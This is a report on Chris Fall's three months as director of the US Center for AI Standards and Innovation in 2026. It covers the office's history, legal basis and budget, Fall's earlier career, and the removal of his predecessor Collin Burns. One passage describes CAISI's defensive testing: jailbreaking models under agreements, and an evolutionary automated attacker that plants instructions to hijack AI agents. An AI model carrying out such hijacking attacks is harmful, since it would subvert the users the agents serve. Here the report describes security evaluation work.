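# Chris Fall as director of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, April to July 2026

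## What the Center for AI Standards and Innovation was in April 2026

Chris Fall directed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government office that tests advanced AI models, for about three months in 2026. He had been a science administrator in the first Trump administration. The Commerce Department appointed him in April and confirmed on 20 July that he had resigned, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026).

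CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of the Commerce Department. NIST has traditionally handled measurement, calibration and quality assurance for American industry, according to *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing paper for a budget hearing. NIST's director oversees CAISI and needs Senate confirmation. The Senate confirmed Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean at Purdue University, as director on 18 May 2026, after Fall had started at CAISI.

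A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. An open-weight model is one that anyone can run by downloading its parameters, the numbers it learned in training. A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model before its developer releases it to the public. Safeguards are the training and filters that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests, such as requests for help making a chemical weapon.

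### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The office began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute (AISI). President Biden had just signed an executive order on AI that gave the Commerce Department several tasks, and the department set up the institute within NIST to carry them out. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, said in February 2024 that the order's tasks came first and that she hoped to build something that would outlast them (NIST, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*).

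In August 2024 the institute signed memorandums of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* described them as the first of their kind between the US government and the industry. Under the agreements, the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after public release, and would work with the companies on research into measuring models' capabilities and risks and reducing those risks. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

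President Trump repealed Biden's order within hours of taking office in January 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). The institute that the order had produced survived, but it narrowly escaped deep cuts by DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting project, and was absent from that winter's AI summit in Paris. By May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* had reported on a draft press release that kept "safety" in the office's name and left its responsibilities largely the same.

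On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the name Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which dropped the word "safety". (A third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, came after Fall had left.) In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. Under the tasks listed below his remarks, CAISI was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as those involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The list put much more weight on foreign rivals. CAISI was to compare American and adversary systems, follow the adoption of foreign AI, and look for backdoors, meaning hidden behavior that someone can trigger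 later. It was also to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments and secure American dominance of international AI standards.

CAISI would continue much of the old work, including signing voluntary agreements with developers, evaluating their models, writing guidelines and coordinating with other agencies. It would remain within NIST.

Outside readers disagreed about how much had changed. Writing for the Harvard Kennedy School the next day, Paulo Carvao (2025) saw a shift of emphasis from safety to secure innovation. Carvao also found Lutnick's wording somewhat contradictory, since it invoked national security standards while promising that standards would not limit anyone. MacKenzie reported in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation,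 took the announcement to mean that the core mission would continue under a new name.

The office's later work supports Carson's reading for the technical side. In slides for an outside advisory committee on 27 March 2026, a month before Fall arrived, NIST (2026) credited CAISI with an experiment that the office had published in January 2025, when it was still AISI. The work on China, however, was a change. By March the office had published a report on what the Chinese company DeepSeek's models could do and how far they repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. The second subject came from the AI Action Plan, the White House strategy of July 2025, which called for research on how far Chinese models agree with party positions.

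### What the office could and could not do

CAISI tests unreleased American models because their developers let it. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a recruitment page from December 2025, states that leading companies take part "on a voluntary basis". The March slides spell out what a memorandum gives the office:

- privileged access to models before and after deployment;
- confidential exchange of test results, so that the developer can improve its safeguards and both sides can improve their methods;
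- a waiver of the company's terms of service, which would otherwise forbid the tester to jailbreak the model, that is, to trick it past its safeguards.

At that point CAISI had three such memorandums with frontier laboratories, which NIST did not name. It had others with the UK's AI Security Institute and the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. Under separate research agreements, organizations such as METR, RAND, Scale AI and SecureBio gave CAISI private benchmarks and data. CAISI needs no agreement to test open-weight models, so it could test DeepSeek's without the company's help.

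CAISI ran automated tests of general ability in software engineering, reasoning and mathematics, and evaluated models for capabilities with military or criminal uses in cyber operations, chemistry and biology. It also tested whether an attacker could hijack agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, by planting instructions in material they read. For these tests, CAISI built a working imitation of Google's office software and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. It also built an automated attacker that works like biological evolution, generating attacks, keeping the ones that work best and refining them. A model's security is measured by how much of this effort it takes to break the model. NIST's reason for building the attacker was that fixed security tests often overstate how well models withstand an opponent who adapts. The attacker found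 strong attacks against leading models in general, and the Chinese models were considerably more vulnerable than the American ones.

CAISI chaired the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. Its other members in March 2026 were the departments of Energy, Homeland Security and War, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. The taskforce pooled their specialists for evaluations and passed the findings to national security agencies.

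CAISI also wrote voluntary guidance. A draft on how to run automated evaluations so that others can reproduce them was open for comment until 31 March 2026. Two other publications covered the statistics of evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. A request for information on AI agent security had drawn about 400 submissions, and guidelines on the subject were in preparation.

Developers did not need CAISI's approval to release a model, and CAISI could not stop a release because of a bad test result. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed out in July 2026 that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies had a legal duty to heed its findings. The Commerce Department can use export controls to restrict technology, but that power belongs to a different part of the department, the Bureau of Industry and Security.

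### Legal basis and the Obernolte bill

No statute created CAISI. When Fall took over, its basis was Lutnick's announcement, NIST's general authority and the AI Action Plan, in which NIST counted seventeen tasks for the office. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, noted in a budget analysis that spring that the plan recommends actions to agencies but does not bind them. Congress had recognized the office only in spending decisions. Federal Budget IQ quotes the explanatory statement for fiscal 2026, which set aside up to $10 million for CAISI by name. A later secretary could therefore rename the office again or change its tasks without asking Congress.

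Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had been calling for a law to make it permanent. On 27 April 2026 he and Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced a package of more than twenty AI proposals, the American Leadership in AI Act, which would establish the center within NIST, according to BillTrack50's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026). His narrower bill, H.R. 9363, followed on 18 June. Most of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would write existing practice into law, including the voluntary agreements. It would also change several things:

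- The office would become the Center for AI Security and Innovation, with a director whom the Commerce Secretary must appoint within three months.
- Its agreements with companies could cover classified evaluations. The June 2025 statement had put CAISI in charge of unclassified ones only.
- The director would have a place in any White House interagency process on AI policy, and could send recommendations straight to the National Security Council.
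- Information from developers would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and no government, federal or local, could use it to regulate the company that supplied it.
- The Secretary could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal federal pay rules.

The bill expressly withholds regulatory, rulemaking and enforcement authority from the center, so it would still not license models. The section lapses five years after enactment. The bill authorizes $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

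The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026, keeping the sum at $20 million. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte thought this "insufficient" and offered, then withdrew, an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year. Transformer, citing two people familiar with the discussions, reports instead that a House rule on spending ceilings blocked the larger figure before anyone could formally propose it. Roll Call's account is better supported, because Roll Call covered the session and FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* also reports that Obernolte offered and withdrew the amendment.

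In June, Obernolte and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a much larger draft, the Great American AI Act, which would bring CAISI closer to being a regulator. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire private auditors licensed by CAISI, which would have a budget of $300 million over three years, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The draft would also override many state AI laws, which turned most Democrats against it. In late July, its provisions on audits and transparency reports reappeared in a stand-alone bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

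H.R. 9363 had gone no further by mid-September. House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September 2026 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Two days earlier, *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (St. George, 2026) reported that no vote on AI regulation was likely soon.

### Money and staff

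CAISI's budget was small for the work it had been assigned. FedScoop reported that it received $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. IFP estimated that CAISI had about $15 million available, because it could also draw on a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology. IFP also estimated that a minimal version of CAISI's assigned work would cost $26 million a year and that all of it would cost $84 million a year.

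Before Fall arrived, the administration had asked to raise CAISI's budget from about $11 million to $27 million for fiscal 2027, according to the House Science Committee. Slides that NIST (2026) showed in June put the proposed budget at $28 million. The difference probably comes from about $1 million in routine adjustments to NIST's wider AI budget, which the committee counted separately. The request also included 34 new AI posts.

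Those posts would add to CAISI's existing staff, whose number the budget papers do not give. Transformer gives only a comparison with the British institute, which it says had more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its funding. It also reported that people in Washington rated CAISI's few specialists among the strongest technical staff in the government. The specialists worked from offices in Washington and San Francisco.

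### Who led the office before April 2026

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly, until then an economic policy aide to President Biden, as the first director on 7 February 2024. She also named Elham Tabassi, NIST's chief AI adviser, as chief technology officer. In April 2024 Raimondo added five more people, among them Paul Christiano as head of AI safety, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Christiano had led work at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He still held the CAISI post in July 2026.

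The official record of who ran the office is thinner after the change of administration. When Lutnick renamed it in June 2025, Craig Burkhardt was above CAISI as acting director of NIST, but slides from that month (NIST, 2025) do not show who ran CAISI day to day. In March 2026 NIST had Andrew Kane, the chief of staff, introduce the office to its advisers, and did not identify a director.

David Sacks was never the head of CAISI, though some news reports in July 2026 described him as a former head. He was President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, a White House post outside NIST's chain of command, and he does not appear in NIST's announcements of the office's leaders. The director immediately before Fall was Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher whom the White House removed in April 2026, four days after he started.

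## Chris Fall's career before CAISI

Fall trained as a neuroscientist. He left academia in about 2010 and went on to manage research, first for the Navy and the White House, then at the Energy Department and at MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the federal government.

### Neuroscience and naval research

Fall has a bachelor's degree in mechanical engineering and a doctorate in neuroscience from the University of Virginia, and an MBA from Northwestern University, according to his official Department of Energy biography, *Dr. Chris Fall*. He held postdoctoral fellowships at the Institute for Theoretical Dynamics at the University of California, Davis, and at New York University's Center for Neural Science. He then joined the faculty of the University of Illinois at Chicago, in the departments of bioengineering and of anatomy and cell biology.

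His research covered neuroscience, bioengineering and systems biology, which studies how the parts of a living system work together. According to MITRE (2021), he was also a senior scientist at Informed Simplifications, a startup that worked on computational methods for neuroscience. He wrote 24 peer-reviewed research papers and four chapters and review articles, according to *Chris Fall, Ph.D*, a biography from Oak Ridge Associated Universities (ORAU).

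Fall came to Washington for a one-year science policy fellowship at the Office of Naval Research (ONR), which funds research for the Navy, and worked there on innovation strategies. In his *Opening Statement* to a Senate committee on 26 June 2018 (misdated 2017 in the printed copy), he joked that the Navy persuaded him to stay by taking him to an aircraft carrier at sea. According to Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, Fall ran ONR's international liaison office in 2012 and 2013. He was deputy director of research in 2013 and 2014, responsible for science education and workforce programs.

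After three years at the White House, Fall returned to ONR in 2017 as acting chief scientist and head of the research directorate. He briefly managed the Navy's entire basic research portfolio. Official biographies credit him with more than seven years at ONR, but that total includes his years on loan to the White House.

### The White House science office

Fall worked at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) from August 2014 to 2017, under Presidents Obama and Trump. He started as assistant director for defense programs. For about half his time there, he led the National Security and International Affairs Division because it had no Senate-confirmed head.

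The division coordinated science policy among the agencies that ran laboratories, but ran none itself. Fall said his team covered defense, the intelligence agencies, homeland security, biosecurity, nuclear security and scientific cooperation with other countries.

At the 2018 hearing, Sen. Cory Gardner, a Colorado Republican, asked Fall whether the government knew enough about other countries' work on supercomputers and quantum computers. Fall replied that OSTP had watched this closely while he was there, but that the intelligence side could use more resources to follow basic science and technology. Gardner also asked how to stop intellectual property from leaking to competitors. Ambrose (2018) reports in *DOE R&D Nominees Face Senate Committee* that Fall personally believed the United States had to "out-innovate and out-compete" its rivals. He thought shorter-term measures such as trade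 restrictions worked less well in science because information moves easily.

### ARPA-E and the wait for confirmation

In January 2018 Fall moved to the Energy Department as principal deputy director of the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), which funds early-stage energy technology. He ran the agency because it had no director, according to *President to Nominate DOE Office of Science Director* (2018). His Energy Department biography also lists him as a senior adviser to the under secretary for energy but gives no dates.

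Fall compared ARPA-E to special forces and admired the way it worked more than any single project. Congress had let the agency hire technical experts for fixed terms and keep its research money from one year to the next, and its managers delegated decisions to the people closest to the work. In his written answers to senators, published as the Senate energy committee's *Questions for the Record* (2018), he said he hoped to bring part of this culture to his next job. The agency's future was uncertain at the time, and that June the administration proposed merging it with other energy offices.

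Fall's next job was director of the department's Office of Science, a post vacant since President Obama's appointee, the physicist Cherry Murray, left in January 2017. President Trump announced in May 2018 that he would nominate Fall, according to Daley, in *Chris Fall Picked to Lead the Department of Energy's Office of Science*. His June hearing went smoothly. Sen. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, was pleased that the president had picked a scientist.

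Senators pressed him harder in written questions, mostly about how he would handle political pressure. Sen. Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, asked whether he would protect the office from political interference, and Fall said yes. Sen. Tammy Duckworth, an Illinois Democrat, asked whether he would oppose the administration's proposal to cut the office's funding by 14 percent. He said he would defend the administration's budget and then carry out whatever Congress and the president agreed on. On climate change, he wrote that human emissions contribute to it but did not adopt Sen. Tina Smith's wording that they overwhelmingly drive it. His answers suggest that he would give his superiors honest advice in private and support their positions in public.

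The Senate did not confirm Fall before that Congress ended. The committee took up his nomination again in 2019. Its *Questions for the Record Submitted to Dr. Christopher Fall* from the new Congress contains only two questions, one on scientific integrity and one on climate research funds. The Senate confirmed him in May 2019, a year after Trump announced the choice, and he took office at the end of the month.

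### Running the Office of Science

The Office of Science is the largest funder of basic physical science in the United States. It is responsible for 10 of the department's 17 national laboratories and for large instruments, such as particle accelerators and X-ray sources, that outside researchers can apply to use. Its annual budget was about $7 billion when Fall testified to a House subcommittee on 15 January 2020. He put the number of shared facilities at 27 (Fall, 2020, *Testimony of Hon. Chris Fall*).

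Three career officials ran much of the office under him, and a Department of Energy page archived in December 2020 lists their duties. Steve Binkley, the principal deputy and a former head of the office's computing program, worked out what money and staff the office needed. Harriet Kung directed the research programs, including computing, and Juston Fontaine oversaw the laboratories' operations. Because these officials ran so much of the office, it is hard to tell from budgets and announcements which decisions were Fall's own.

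Fall described repairing the laboratories as one of his own priorities. Most dated from the Cold War or earlier, and he thought it irresponsible to build new accelerators at sites with failing electricity and water systems. Berkeley's laboratory had shut down twice within a couple of months because of the California fires.

He also had to defend budgets smaller than the ones Congress had passed. In March 2020 he presented a request of $5.84 billion for fiscal 2021, more than $1 billion below the office's budget at the time. In *Statement of Hon. Chris Fall* (2020), he described seven new research initiatives in the request but did not mention the reduction. He had been more direct that January, when Rep. Lizzie Fletcher, the Texas Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, asked about ITER, an international fusion experiment. Fall conceded that the administration had requested less than the United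 States had committed to pay under its agreement with the other partners, but he would not discuss the reasons.

### AI and supercomputing

At his 2018 hearing, Fall listed AI as a priority alongside exascale computing, engineering biology, microelectronics and quantum information science. He said the energy secretary and the under secretary for science had already set these priorities.

Fall gave his fullest account of the subject as the only witness at the January 2020 hearing, transcribed in the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *The Department of Energy's Office of Science* (2020). The department was then building three exascale supercomputers, which perform a billion billion calculations per second. Fall explained that engineers were designing their processors to handle AI as well as scientists' traditional simulations. Some new types of AI hardware could not yet work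 at that scale, so the office planned to connect small experimental machines to the large ones to test them. The office was also rewriting scientific software for the new computers. Fall expected the United States to finish an exascale machine before China did, but Rep. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat whose district included Argonne National Laboratory, was less confident.

The office had $71 million for AI and machine learning that year. Foster asked whether some of it could cover a shortfall in the budget for Aurora, the exascale computer planned for Argonne. Fall would not promise to move the money, and said the office had not yet decided where all of it would go. He said AI could sort the large amounts of data that scientific instruments produce and help operators run particle accelerators. He was particularly enthusiastic about using it to manage the laboratories, including their purchasing,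 personnel and energy use, and compared this with how Google and Amazon used AI to increase their profits.

He also said that the Energy Department had recently set up an Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office, which had no research programs of its own. Its job was to keep different parts of the department from developing the same thing, and to find commercial products the department could buy instead. Fall took part in White House groups that coordinated AI work across agencies, including the Defense Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, and he thought the coordination was going well.

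In 2020, Rep. Michael Cloud, a Texas Republican, asked Fall how American AI compared with China's. Fall called it a "footrace" and said it was hard to tell who was ahead. He added that China had more AI researchers and was collecting data on its people in ways that the United States rejected on principle. He cited no measurements of the AI systems. CAISI later addressed the same question by running American and Chinese models on the same tests.

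### Quantum research and research security

The National Quantum Initiative Act of 2018 supported quantum research. In January 2020 the Office of Science opened a competition to choose new quantum research centers, and took advice from ARPA-E's staff on how to move quickly. Two months later Fall asked Congress for money to begin linking the national laboratories through an entangled quantum network. Such a network connects distant devices through entanglement, a quantum effect in which the states of separate particles depend on each other. Fall wanted the laboratories' network to become the foundation of a commercial national network.

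His office was also tightening its rules on foreign access. The department had stopped employing people who belonged to foreign talent recruitment programs, through which governments such as China's recruit scientists who work abroad. It had also drawn up a list of sensitive technologies to decide where its laboratories could work with partners from countries it considered risky. Fall's office began to enforce old rules requiring researchers to disclose their funding and affiliations, which he admitted agencies had neglected. Dan Brouillette, then the deputy energy secretary, had started the policy, and Fall carried it out.

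He did not want to cut off Chinese scientists altogether. He called China "a science and technology juggernaut" and expected that the two countries would have to work together in some areas. He also waited to impose the new rules on universities until other funding agencies, such as the National Science Foundation, could adopt them too.

### The pandemic response

In 2020 the department set up the National Virtual Biotechnology Laboratory to coordinate its research on COVID-19. It was a consortium with no building of its own, through which all 17 national laboratories shared their experts and equipment, with emergency money from Congress. In *Biological Research at the Department of Energy* (2020), Mary Maxon credits Fall's leadership for its creation. She was a senior official at the Berkeley laboratory, which Fall's office oversaw, so she was well placed to know but not independent.

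The consortium worked on new tests and possible drug targets, gave epidemiological and logistical support, and used 3D printing to relieve supply shortages. Its supercomputers simulated billions of possible interactions between drugs and their targets, according to testimony to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. Researchers at the Joint Genome Institute, a Berkeley facility that the consortium supported, analyzed more than 80,000 coronavirus genomes to develop machine-learning methods for studying how the virus evolved.

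According to MITRE's biographies, Fall led the department's response to the pandemic. He shared leadership of the consortium with Streiffer, deputy director for science and technology at Argonne, who testified in 2021 that he had been its co-director for 15 months.

### MITRE, CRDF Global and the Commerce Department

Fall left the Energy Department in 2021, and on 1 December MITRE named him vice president for applied sciences, a new position. He was responsible for more than 1,100 staff and for research in quantum computing, materials, synthetic biology and space. He also oversaw five innovation centers, none of them an AI center. MITRE's *Chris Fall* lists them as life, physical and health sciences; transportation; economics; acquisition; and enterprise strategy.

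He held several outside positions during these years, many connected with security. He joined the BioTech Task Force of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS's *Dr. Chris Fall* includes biosecurity in his MITRE portfolio. He also had board or advisory roles at the Council on Strategic Risks and at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another think tank, which hired him as a vice president in October 2026 (CSIS (2026)). In April 2024 he joined the board of CRDF Global, which Cooper (2024) describes as a nonprofit cybersecurity organization.

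Sources differ on how long he stayed at MITRE. Bennet gives three years, while MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, gives nearly four and cites Fall's LinkedIn profile. They could both be right if he stayed more than three years but less than four. Nearly four years from December 2021 would put his departure around autumn 2025.

Fall probably worked for himself for a time after leaving MITRE, since the undated ORAU biography calls him a consultant who previously worked there. He then became senior adviser to the deputy secretary of commerce, according to Bennet. MeriTalk's report on his CAISI appointment omits this post and gives MITRE as his most recent employer. If he left MITRE in the autumn, he held the Commerce post for little more than half a year at most.

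Deputy Secretary Paul Dabbar, who managed the department's daily business, had worked with Fall before. Dabbar was the Energy Department's under secretary for science when Fall was nominated, and *Testimony of Under Secretary for Science Paul Dabbar* (Dabbar, 2019) shows that he still held that post in April 2019.

### How his experience matched the CAISI job

Fall had managed far larger organizations than CAISI. The Office of Science had $71 million for AI in 2020, about seven times CAISI's appropriation for fiscal 2026. CAISI's difficulty, though, was recruiting and keeping a small number of specialists whom AI companies could pay much more. Fall had described a similar problem to Congress in 2020, when he said that the national laboratories were losing staff to better-paid work, particularly in AI and computer science, and that the government made it too hard for people to leave and come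 back. At ARPA-E he had worked with special hiring powers, which CAISI would gain only if Congress passed a bill like Obernolte's.

His national security experience was a closer match. He had worked in the Department of Energy and, through the Navy, the Department of War, both members of CAISI's TRAINS Taskforce. At the White House, his job had been to coordinate agencies like these. His background in biology and biosecurity was also relevant to CAISI's tests of whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon.

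Fall had much less experience with AI models. His official biographies list no work on testing models or their safeguards, and no job at an AI company. At the Energy Department he had dealt with AI as a funder and user, mostly for scientific research, and he left nearly two years before ChatGPT made large language models widely known. His predecessor, Collin Burns, had come to CAISI directly from Anthropic. On technical questions, Fall would have had to rely on CAISI's staff, including Paul Christiano, much as he had relied on career deputies at the Office of Science.

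The record is thinnest for the years just before Fall's appointment. MITRE's announcements give the size of his division and the subjects it covered, but few results. Bennet gives only Fall's title at the Commerce Department, so it is unclear whether he had dealt with CAISI before he took charge of it.

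## April 2026: Collin Burns is removed and Fall is chosen

Fall was the administration's second choice that month. The Commerce Department had first picked Collin Burns, who came from the AI company Anthropic. At the time, the administration was fighting Anthropic in court and asking for more access to its newest model.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Early in 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon were negotiating how the military could use the company's Claude models in classified work. The Pentagon wanted unrestricted use. According to MeriTalk, Anthropic told it that the models could not be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The military already relied on Claude and had used it in the raid against Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. According to The New York Times' *Why the Pentagon Wants to Destroy Anthropic*, the relationship broke down over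 whether the government could use AI to watch Americans through commercially available data.

Secretary of War Pete Hegseth then declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk to national security". The government usually reserves that label for foreign adversaries, and Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) called its use against Anthropic unprecedented. The White House also considered an executive order aimed at the company. A court case over the dispute began in California on 9 March and was ongoing when Burns arrived at the Commerce Department.

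The hostility began before the Pentagon dispute. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it stirred up fear of AI to win rules that would favor it over smaller competitors. Fortune (2026) traced the conflict partly to Anthropic's refusal to flatter the White House when nearly every other major technology company had done so.

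### Mythos Preview

In the second week of April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company decided not to release it to the public. In early tests the model found hundreds of flaws that nobody had noticed, according to *Weekly 04-27-2026* (2026), a policy newsletter from Nimitz Tech. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to a group of cloud, security and other companies so that they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. In *Anthropic tries to keep its new AI model away from cyberattackers* (2026), SiliconANGLE doubted that limiting access would keep such abilities from hackers for long.

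These abilities alarmed senior officials. That spring, Vice President JD Vance warned the heads of the largest AI companies on a call that such models could start cyberattacks on small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, which local governments were not equipped to handle (ThreatBeat's *Cyber Briefing* (2026)). By 5 May the White House was preparing to control the release of the most powerful new models, reversing its earlier policy, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

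The government also wanted to use Mythos, and the National Security Agency already had it despite Hegseth's label. AP's *White House Chief of Staff Meets with Anthropic CEO* (2026) reported that White House chief of staff Susie Wiles met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on Friday 17 April to discuss the model. The White House called the meeting "productive and constructive", and the administration was seeking wider access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). Burns reportedly started work the following Monday.

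### Who Burns is

Burns is a machine-learning researcher who worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic. In 2020 he co-wrote MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects that AI companies used for years to compare their models.

At OpenAI, Burns was the lead author of a 2023 study on how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The researchers used a weak AI model, about as capable as GPT-2, in place of the human supervisor. They trained the much stronger GPT-4 on the weak model's answers to a set of questions, including its mistakes. GPT-4 ended up more accurate than the weak model, but less accurate than when it was trained on correct answers.

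According to his LinkedIn profile, Burns had been on Anthropic's technical staff since December 2024, more than a year before the Commerce Department picked him.

The department did not explain the choice of Burns to the Daily Signal, a conservative news site. An official only thanked him for his willingness to serve. The most likely reason is his technical knowledge. CAISI's main work was testing models, and Burns had helped write one of the best-known tests. He also had inside knowledge of how two of the companies that had signed agreements with the office trained their models.

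### The week of 20 April

The two main accounts disagree on whether Burns ever ran CAISI. They are Ian Duncan's "White House pushed out new AI official after just four days on the job" in The Washington Post and Mitchell's (2026) *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, published by the Daily Signal on 23 April.

According to Duncan's sources, Burns started on Monday 20 April. The White House then realized that he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's summary of the Post's report, though it is not clear on which day. Nimitz Tech mentions a lack of internal vetting. If that is right, the mistake was elementary, since Burns's public LinkedIn profile listed his job at Anthropic.

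The White House forced Burns out on Thursday 23 April, according to the Post. Mitchell named Fall as the new director in an article published the same day. She wrote that the Commerce Department had selected Fall while Burns was still "in the onboarding process". The first version of her article also said that Burns would leave CAISI. The Daily Signal removed this and added a note about the change, without giving a reason.

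About a week later, a spokesperson for NIST confirmed Fall's appointment to MeriTalk.

| | The Washington Post | Mitchell |
|---|---|---|
| Burns's position | Started on 20 April | Still being onboarded |
| Who made the decision | The White House | The Commerce Department |
| Reason | His work at Anthropic | The department "decided to move in a different direction" |
| Sources | Unnamed | Unnamed people familiar with the matter, an unnamed Commerce official and a department spokesman |

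In both accounts, the department chose Burns and then replaced him with Fall within days. The accounts are also partly compatible on the points in the table. Onboarding, which includes paperwork and security checks, often continues after a new employee's first day, so Burns could have been at work all week without finishing it. The White House could have made the decision and left the Commerce Department to carry it out. The official's phrase about a different direction gives no reason, so it does not contradict the Post's explanation.

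The accounts conflict most clearly on whether Burns had taken up the job. The Post's version is more likely. Mitchell first reported that Burns was leaving CAISI, which implied that he was already there, so both reporters seem to have started with similar information. The department also had a reason to describe the episode as a change of plan, since that would be less embarrassing than removing a director in his first week.

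Later coverage does little to settle the question. In July, Mitchell (2026) repeated in *SCOOP* that Burns had still been onboarding. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reported that month that the administration had pushed him out after four days, but cited no source of its own for this.

### The official reason for choosing Fall

The department's spokesman told Mitchell that Fall had the "scientific leadership" needed for the United States to lead the world in evaluating frontier models. He also mentioned technical standards that protect national and economic security. The department gave MeriTalk the same explanation a week later.

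Fall had run the Office of Science and a large research division at MITRE, which supports the claim about leadership. His record does not explain why the department preferred him to Burns, who had much more experience with the models CAISI was testing. The statement did not mention Burns or Anthropic.

### Likely reasons that the department did not give

No official has publicly given any of the following reasons, so they are inferences from Fall's career and from the timing.

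The best-supported explanation for Fall's selection is that he had no known tie to a frontier AI company. If the White House removed Burns because of his tie to Anthropic, it would have wanted a successor who did not face the same objection. Fall's biographies list no job at an AI company. He could still have had smaller connections, because ORAU describes him as a consultant without naming his clients.

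Bennet reported that Fall was already a senior adviser at the Commerce Department. *2026 JUDGES*, an undated list of judges for an event that year, supports this, giving his position as "Senior Advisor, U.S. Department of Commerce". The department's leaders therefore knew him and could move him without recruiting from outside.

The deputy secretary, Paul Dabbar, probably knew Fall best, from the Energy Department. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Paul M. Dabbar* describes how he managed most of the Energy Department's national laboratories and was responsible for advanced computing, work that overlapped with that of Fall's office. Dabbar may well have suggested Fall for CAISI, but there is no direct evidence that he did.

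The department may have chosen Fall partly because it needed a replacement quickly. It named him on the day that Burns reportedly left. Unlike his post at the Office of Science, the CAISI job needed no Senate vote. Choosing someone from within the department also reduced the risk of another surprise in a candidate's background. In July a Commerce official said the appointment had been temporary from the start, which would fit a hurried choice. In April, however, the department had called Fall the "next Director" and had not mentioned an acting or interim role.

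Fall had held a Senate-confirmed post in the first Trump administration, and in 2018 he assured senators that he would defend the administration's budget. This record would have made him a politically safe choice. It cannot have been the only consideration, because many former Trump officials had no scientific background. Fall had also worked in President Obama's White House, which evidently did not disqualify him.

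### Was Anthropic a conflict of interest?

CAISI tested models from Anthropic and its competitors, so a director who had just left Anthropic would see its rivals' weaknesses. Those rivals might hesitate to share as much with CAISI, and outsiders might doubt a favorable result for Anthropic even if the tests were sound.

Federal ethics rules generally keep new officials out of matters involving a company that employed them in the past year, unless their agency makes an exception. They also generally bar officials from decisions that affect their own financial interests, such as shares in a company. Burns could have left decisions about Anthropic to someone else, but that would have kept him out of some of CAISI's most urgent work, because Anthropic's Mythos was the model that worried the government most that month.

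Critics of Anthropic's influence in Washington already often complained about conflicts of interest. On 17 April, the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) described how Jason Matheny, a technology adviser to President Biden, had hired staff who later pushed for policies that Anthropic supported. Matheny and the staff had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic. The article shows how easily critics could have attacked Burns's appointment, although it was not about him.

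The administration did not exclude everyone with a past connection to Anthropic. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, kept his job even though he had been a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, until he joined the institute in 2024. But he had left the trust two years earlier and had not been chosen to run the office. The objection to Burns was probably both that he had left Anthropic so recently and that his new job was so prominent.

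### Would the removal deter other researchers?

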